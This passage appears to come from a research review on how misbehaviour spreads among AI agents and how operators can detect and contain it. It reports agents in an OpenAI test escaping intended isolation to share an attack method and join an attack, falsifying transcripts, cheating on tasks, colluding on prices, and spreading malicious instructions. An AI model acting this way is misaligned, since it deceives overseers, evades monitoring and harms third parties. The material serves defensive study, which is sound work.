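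This measure cannot distinguish influence from random movement, because a distance is positive whichever direction the weights move. When Liu replaced the judges with coin tosses, average contagion was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for real judges running on three different models. The difference was not statistically significant, so the real judges showed no detectable influence.

Liu argues that a measure for the whole network still distinguishes real judges (1.30) from coin tosses (1.19). But when the individual figures are similar, this measure is close to 1 plus twice their average. That gives 1.30 for the real judges, as reported, but about 1.34 for the coin tosses, so the published 1.19 looks doubtful.

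Liu also gave the judges neutral instructions, and average contagion rose from 0.151 to 0.247. Liu concludes that the models' built-in preferences matter more than the instructions. If so, some of the apparent spread comes from shared context, because each judge rewards the style its model already favours. But this result comes from a single run, and coin tosses alone produce changes of a similar size.

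### Switching off one part of a simulation

An effect can also come from the program that runs the agents. Liu's *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) begins with a simulation that uses no language model, in which each agent has a set of probabilities for ten kinds of output. Liu measured how unequal these probabilities were and divided the result by the same measure for isolated agents that handled text. A ratio above 1 was meant to show that interaction had amplified a bias.

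Agents that handled text averaged 0.84, and those that handled images averaged 1.40. Most of this difference, which could be mistaken for images making bias spread, came from a module that added noise and a shift to the probabilities of any agent labelled as handling images. With that module off and everything else the same, the image agents' average fell to 0.87. Liu also ran the image agents in isolation.

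| Agents that handled images | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Isolated | 1.52 | 0.99 |

The module raised the measure by about 0.53 both with and without communication. Communication lowered the measure by about 0.12 whether or not the module was present, whereas amplification would have raised it.

Liu recommends the same check for any simulation, which is to switch off the part of the program that could produce the effect by design and measure again with the same random seeds and settings. If the effect disappears, that part of the program produced it.

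In a later test with real images and GPT-4o mini, the measure was 1.72. Liu takes this as support for the original prediction, but the test compares communicating agents that saw images with isolated agents that saw only text. It had no isolated agents that saw the same images, the group that revealed the problem in the simulation. The communication was also artificial, because at every third step the program moved each agent's probabilities 30% of the way towards the group's average.

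### A complete design: panic during an outage

Suppose a company wants to know whether panic spreads among the agents that repair its website during outages. The experimenter prepares 100 simulated outages with different causes. In each run, a seed agent sends prewritten messages to two relay agents, which then write to four responder agents. Messages travel only in that direction. The responders never see the seed agent's messages, so its tone can affect them only through the relays.

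Every relay and responder works on its own copy of the failing website, with the same alerts at the same times. If they shared a website, one agent's rash restart would create a real emergency for the others, and their reaction to it could be mistaken for panic spread by the first agent. The instructions describe the job and do not mention emotion.

The seed agent's alarmed and calm messages contain the same facts and are equally long. Each outage runs under five conditions, or arms.

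| Arm | Seed agent | What the responders read |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Alarmed | The relays' messages |
| Calm | Calm | The relays' messages |
| Cut | Alarmed | The relays' messages from the calm arm |
| Facts only | Alarmed | The factual claims from the relays' messages in the alarmed arm, reworded neutrally |
| Solo | None | Neutral requests to continue |

The main outcome is whether a responder takes a drastic step, such as restoring an old backup or shutting down a healthy server, before running the required diagnostic check. The software logs this, so it needs no judge. The second outcome is the level of alarm in the responders' messages. A blind judge running on a different model scores it, and people check a sample of the scores. The responders' first command serves as a control, because they issue it before any message reaches them and contagion cannot affect it.

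The analysis gives each team one score, the share of its four responders who took a drastic step. For each outage, it subtracts the calm arm's score from the alarmed arm's. It then averages the 100 differences and tests the result by randomly swapping the two arms' labels within outages. The experimenter decides beforehand how large an effect would matter, say 10 percentage points, and preregisters the plan, as Vaid did.

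If a fifth of responders act drastically in the calm arm and ρ is 0.129, the 95% interval would extend about 6.5 points on either side of the estimate. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about an 85% chance of ruling one out if there were no effect. A pilot should check both assumptions, because stronger correlation within teams would require more outages.

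If the whole interval lay below 10 points, the result would be evidence against contagion large enough to matter, provided that the relays had become clearly more alarmed and the logs showed their messages in the responders' context windows. If the relays had stayed calm, the experiment would not have tested for contagion, because the responders would not have been exposed to panic. Frequent drastic steps in every arm, including the solo one, would suggest that the outage or the instructions caused them.

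A higher rate in the alarmed arm than in the calm one would show that the relays' messages changed what the responders did. If the facts-only arm matched the alarmed arm, the relays had probably spread worrying claims rather than a mood. If the responders sounded more alarmed but took no more drastic steps, expressed alarm had spread without affecting the repair. The cut arm should match the calm arm apart from chance. A clear difference would mean the seed agent's alarm was reaching the responders by a route the experimenter had overlooked.

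## Monitoring and containing spread in deployed systems

When agents start to misbehave, their operator usually has only logs to work from, and can use them to identify a likely cause but not to prove it.

### Timing and links

A shared cause, such as a new prompt, tends to affect many agents at about the same time, regardless of whose work they read. Contagion should spread along the links through which agents read each other, reaching each agent only after exposure.

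Anthropic saw the first pattern when 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". They probably did not copy each other, because an agent that had seen the name in use would have had a reason to pick a different one.

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looks more like contagion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that hundreds of agents dropped other projects once a working attack method appeared on this message board. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

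Selection also played a part, because the agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given most of them impossible tasks, which may explain why they were willing to cheat, but not why so many turned to the same target within hours.

The pattern in which misbehaviour appears can mislead operators about whether it spread by contagion or had a shared cause. If every agent reads one shared record on the hour, a cheat posted at 8:50 reaches them all at 9:00, so contagion looks like a shared cause. A shared cause is likely to look like contagion when an operator introduces a new prompt one team at a time, or sends similar tasks to agents that also read each other's work. Misbehaviour then seems to spread between connected agents even though none has copied another.

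In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, where the same file or web page directly affects many agents. Misbehaviour follows exposure in both cases, so to tell them apart, the operator also needs to know who wrote the file or page.

Comparing how agents behaved before exposure is again a useful check. If the agents that first read an example of cheating on Tuesday were already cheating more than others on Monday, something else about them or their tasks probably explains the difference.

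### What to record

These comparisons require a log of what entered each agent's context window, not just what the agent wrote.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every text an agent opened, with its author, version and time | Whether exposure came before the misbehaviour |
| Labels on the text, such as "accepted" | What the agent could learn from the example |
| Model release, prompt version and settings | Whether the affected agents had these in common |
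| Each task and the rule that assigned it | Whether linked agents received similar tasks |
| Changes to tools, tests and shared files | Whether one event reached everyone |

Message times need to be exact because small errors could reverse the apparent order of events when agents respond within seconds. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct their message times and warn of small errors in them.

Agents must also be unable to alter the log. In the OpenAI incident, they had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a safer arrangement for a team of 1,000 agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and every request to the shared code and database passed through a gateway outside the sandboxes. An operator could use such a gateway to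 log which agent read what. A classifier also checked each command before it ran. This kind of check can stop a harmful act but doesn't reveal whether the agent got the idea from another agent.

### Keeping a few agents off the channel

Even complete logs can leave doubt about whether exposed agents had more tempting tasks. An operator can remove this doubt by continuously running a small experiment. The software randomly assigns perhaps 5% of new jobs to fresh agents that can't read the shared record. These agents serve as muted controls, with the same model, prompt and task queue as the others.

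Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding jobs a day, 950 of them with access to the record and 50 without, and a strict hidden check later finds every cheat. Normally 2% of agents cheat in both groups. If the rate among agents with access rose to 10% one day, there would be about 95 cheats in that group instead of 19, and an alarm set at 35 cheats a day would go off. If cases are independent, the alarm would go off by chance only about once in five years.

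The alarm doesn't show what caused the cheating. If the channel is responsible, 2% of the isolated agents should still cheat, but if a bad prompt or batch of tasks is responsible, 10% should. The operator could conclude that the cheating spread by contagion if the number of isolated agents that cheat is no higher than a cut-off.

| | After one day | After three days |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | 50 | 150 |
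| Cheats expected under contagion | 1 | 3 |
| Cheats expected under a shared cause | 5 | 15 |
| Cut-off | 2 | 7 |
| Chance of missing contagion | 8% | 1% |
| Chance of mistaking a shared cause for contagion | 11% | 1% |

Waiting three days allows about 230 more cheats than usual. Disconnecting half of all new jobs from the record for one day after an alarm would be quicker. With 500 isolated agents, the operator would expect 10 cheats under contagion and 50 under a shared cause, a difference that chance would rarely obscure. The cause of a smaller rise is harder to identify. If the cheating rate among connected agents reached only 4%, an operator isolating 50 agents a day would need about 15 days to reduce both error rates (mistaking contagion for a shared cause, and the reverse) to about 5%.

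Both causes may contribute. For example, if 6% of isolated agents cheated, the channel would account for about half of the rise from 2% to 10%.

Cases are rarely independent. One faulty test can affect forty jobs in a day, so the company should base its alarm threshold on how much its own case numbers have varied in the past. Isolation may also be incomplete, because an agent that can't read the record may still find a cheat in the code it has to extend. When Anthropic removed all direct communication between agents in a pricing game, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

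Isolated agents also lose useful help, which may make them more likely to cheat. Giving them a record of thoroughly checked work would reduce this problem.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Random isolation shows whether a channel matters, but not which entry caused the harm. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that traces factual claims. It intercepts each message between agents, splits it into individual claims and compares them with a genealogy graph, which records earlier claims, their sources and how they support or contradict one another.

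The software lets a claim through if it follows from confirmed claims and returns it to the sender, with the evidence against it, if it contradicts them. It treats all other claims as uncertain and, depending on the setting, checks all of them, only those from influential agents, or none.

The researchers planted one false claim in a team's messages, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security notice. They defined defence success as the share of tasks whose final output the claim had not infected.

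| Defence | Success | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 0.32 | 101 | 13,212 |
| Graph, uncertain claims not checked | 0.89 | 150 | 20,789 |
| Graph, influential agents' uncertain claims checked | 0.93 | 179 | 30,947 |
| Graph, all uncertain claims checked | 0.94 | 215 | 56,314 |

The 0.32 success rate was measured with self-review. In a separate test with no defence, the rate was 2.2%. The 0.32 also averages easy and hard cases. Based on the published results, self-review protected about 85% of tasks against the plain claim, which seldom spread anyway, but only 6% against the disguised claims. The lowest-overhead graph setting protected 86% of tasks against disguised claims. It was less dependable on LangGraph, one of the three agent frameworks tested, where success fell to 20% for one combination of task and disguise.

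When the software detected false claims but did not block them, the success rate was 3.1%, hardly better than with no defence. A monitor that only raises alerts would therefore need a person or another program to act on them quickly.

The software can also replay old logs, which helps find where an error entered. But a graph of matching claims doesn't prove influence, because agents can make the same claim independently. That was unlikely with the planted claims because they were so specific. The same method, applied to Anthropic's game builders, might trace 17 uses of "mvp-game-loop" back to the agent that used the name first. Cheating and panic are harder to trace than claims because they don't always involve a statement that the software can check.

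Xie and colleagues also give a condition for the early growth of a rare claim. Let β be the chance per round that an agent adopts it from a given colleague who holds it, and δ the chance that an agent drops it. The claim spreads if

βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads six others, ρ is 6. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the number of agents holding the claim grows by about 10% a round (1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1). If each agent reads only three others, the number shrinks by 5% a round. Removing some links may therefore be enough. The researchers present the condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated forecast.

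### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail without any contagion. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and stayed within a budget, but no program could do both.

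With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability.

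The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. In a regression, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. Neither figure is a causal estimate, because the researchers did not randomise the behaviours.

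The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other, so they probably did not learn this neglect from one another. A simpler explanation is that they all had narrow assignments. Cutting communication channels would be the wrong remedy here. Adding a group chat made Mythos Preview teams much safer on the sepsis task, though it did not reliably help other models.

The researchers also tried appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety document for the whole team. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

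| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

A lead alone achieved almost nothing on the news task, but combining the two measures was the best team arrangement on both tasks. The gains involved a trade-off because the safety and business goals conflicted by design. For example, a program that catches more sepsis cases usually also treats more patients who don't have it.

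### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the operator finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents that can read the record misbehave | Contagion | Remove or relabel the entry, warn agents early, add a verifier |
| Isolated agents also misbehave, after a prompt change | Shared instructions | Repair the prompt |
| Isolated agents also misbehave, on certain tasks | Faulty tasks | Repair the tasks or tests |
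| Isolated agents also misbehave, but only on one model | A quirk of the model | Vary the models |
| No agent tests the finished work | Diffusion of responsibility | Appoint a safety lead and write a safety document |

Removing a bad entry is safer than relabelling it. In Vaid's teams, copying fell only from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% on GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% on gpt-5.6-luna. Agents that have already read the entry may also need a fresh context, since reading it can affect their next task.

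A verifier will reject some honest work, and the share of its rejections that are mistaken depends on how common cheating is. Suppose it catches 90% of cheats and wrongly rejects 5% of honest work. If 2% of 1,000 submissions are cheats, it rejects 18 cheats and 49 honest submissions, so nearly three quarters of its rejections are mistaken. If 10% are cheats, it rejects 90 cheats and 45 honest submissions, so only a third are mistaken. An operator could therefore reserve the strictest checks for the period after an alarm, when cheating is probably more common.

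Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from another developer's family, so that both are less likely to go wrong together. But in Beaumaster and Schrater's card games, teams of different models still shared errors caused by hard cases.

General warnings can make agents less cooperative. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction that could spread to the others. They tested several defences, and separately checked whether agents with each one would still follow strange but harmless requests.

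| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing a malicious request | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented some attacks but made agents refuse many more harmless requests. The false memories avoided this problem, perhaps because an example shows more precisely what to refuse. All the models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so the size of the trade-off may differ now. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

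Isolating agents can make them slightly or much less effective. Anthropic compared 45 agents that coordinated a search for software vulnerabilities with agents that worked independently. In the parts of the code that the independent agents had to search, both approaches found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of computing. But the coordinating agents also built their own tools and chose where to look, and about half of their 266 finds were outside those parts.

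### What developers test in groups

Developers have begun testing groups of agents, though rarely for contagion. As of August 2026, Anderson had found only two examples of group tests in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model: a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money.

In a closer test of contagion that month, Anthropic had an agent make decisions using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a rate set by the experimenters, and the reports overlapped enough for the agent to work out which one. As the lying increased, accuracy fell to about 62% for Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Because the experimenters controlled the lies, the results are good evidence that false reports changed the agents' decisions.

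Anthropic also tested whether groups listen to a member who knows something important. Each of four agents had some of the facts about a choice, and the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Making agents more suspicious of each other might improve the first result and worsen this one.

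Tests of single agents need monitoring for contagion too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them ended up on the message board. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated on OpenAI's premises over six days, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Vaid argues that developers evaluating new models should let agents see other agents' graded work. Such a test would measure contagion only if it included a matched control.
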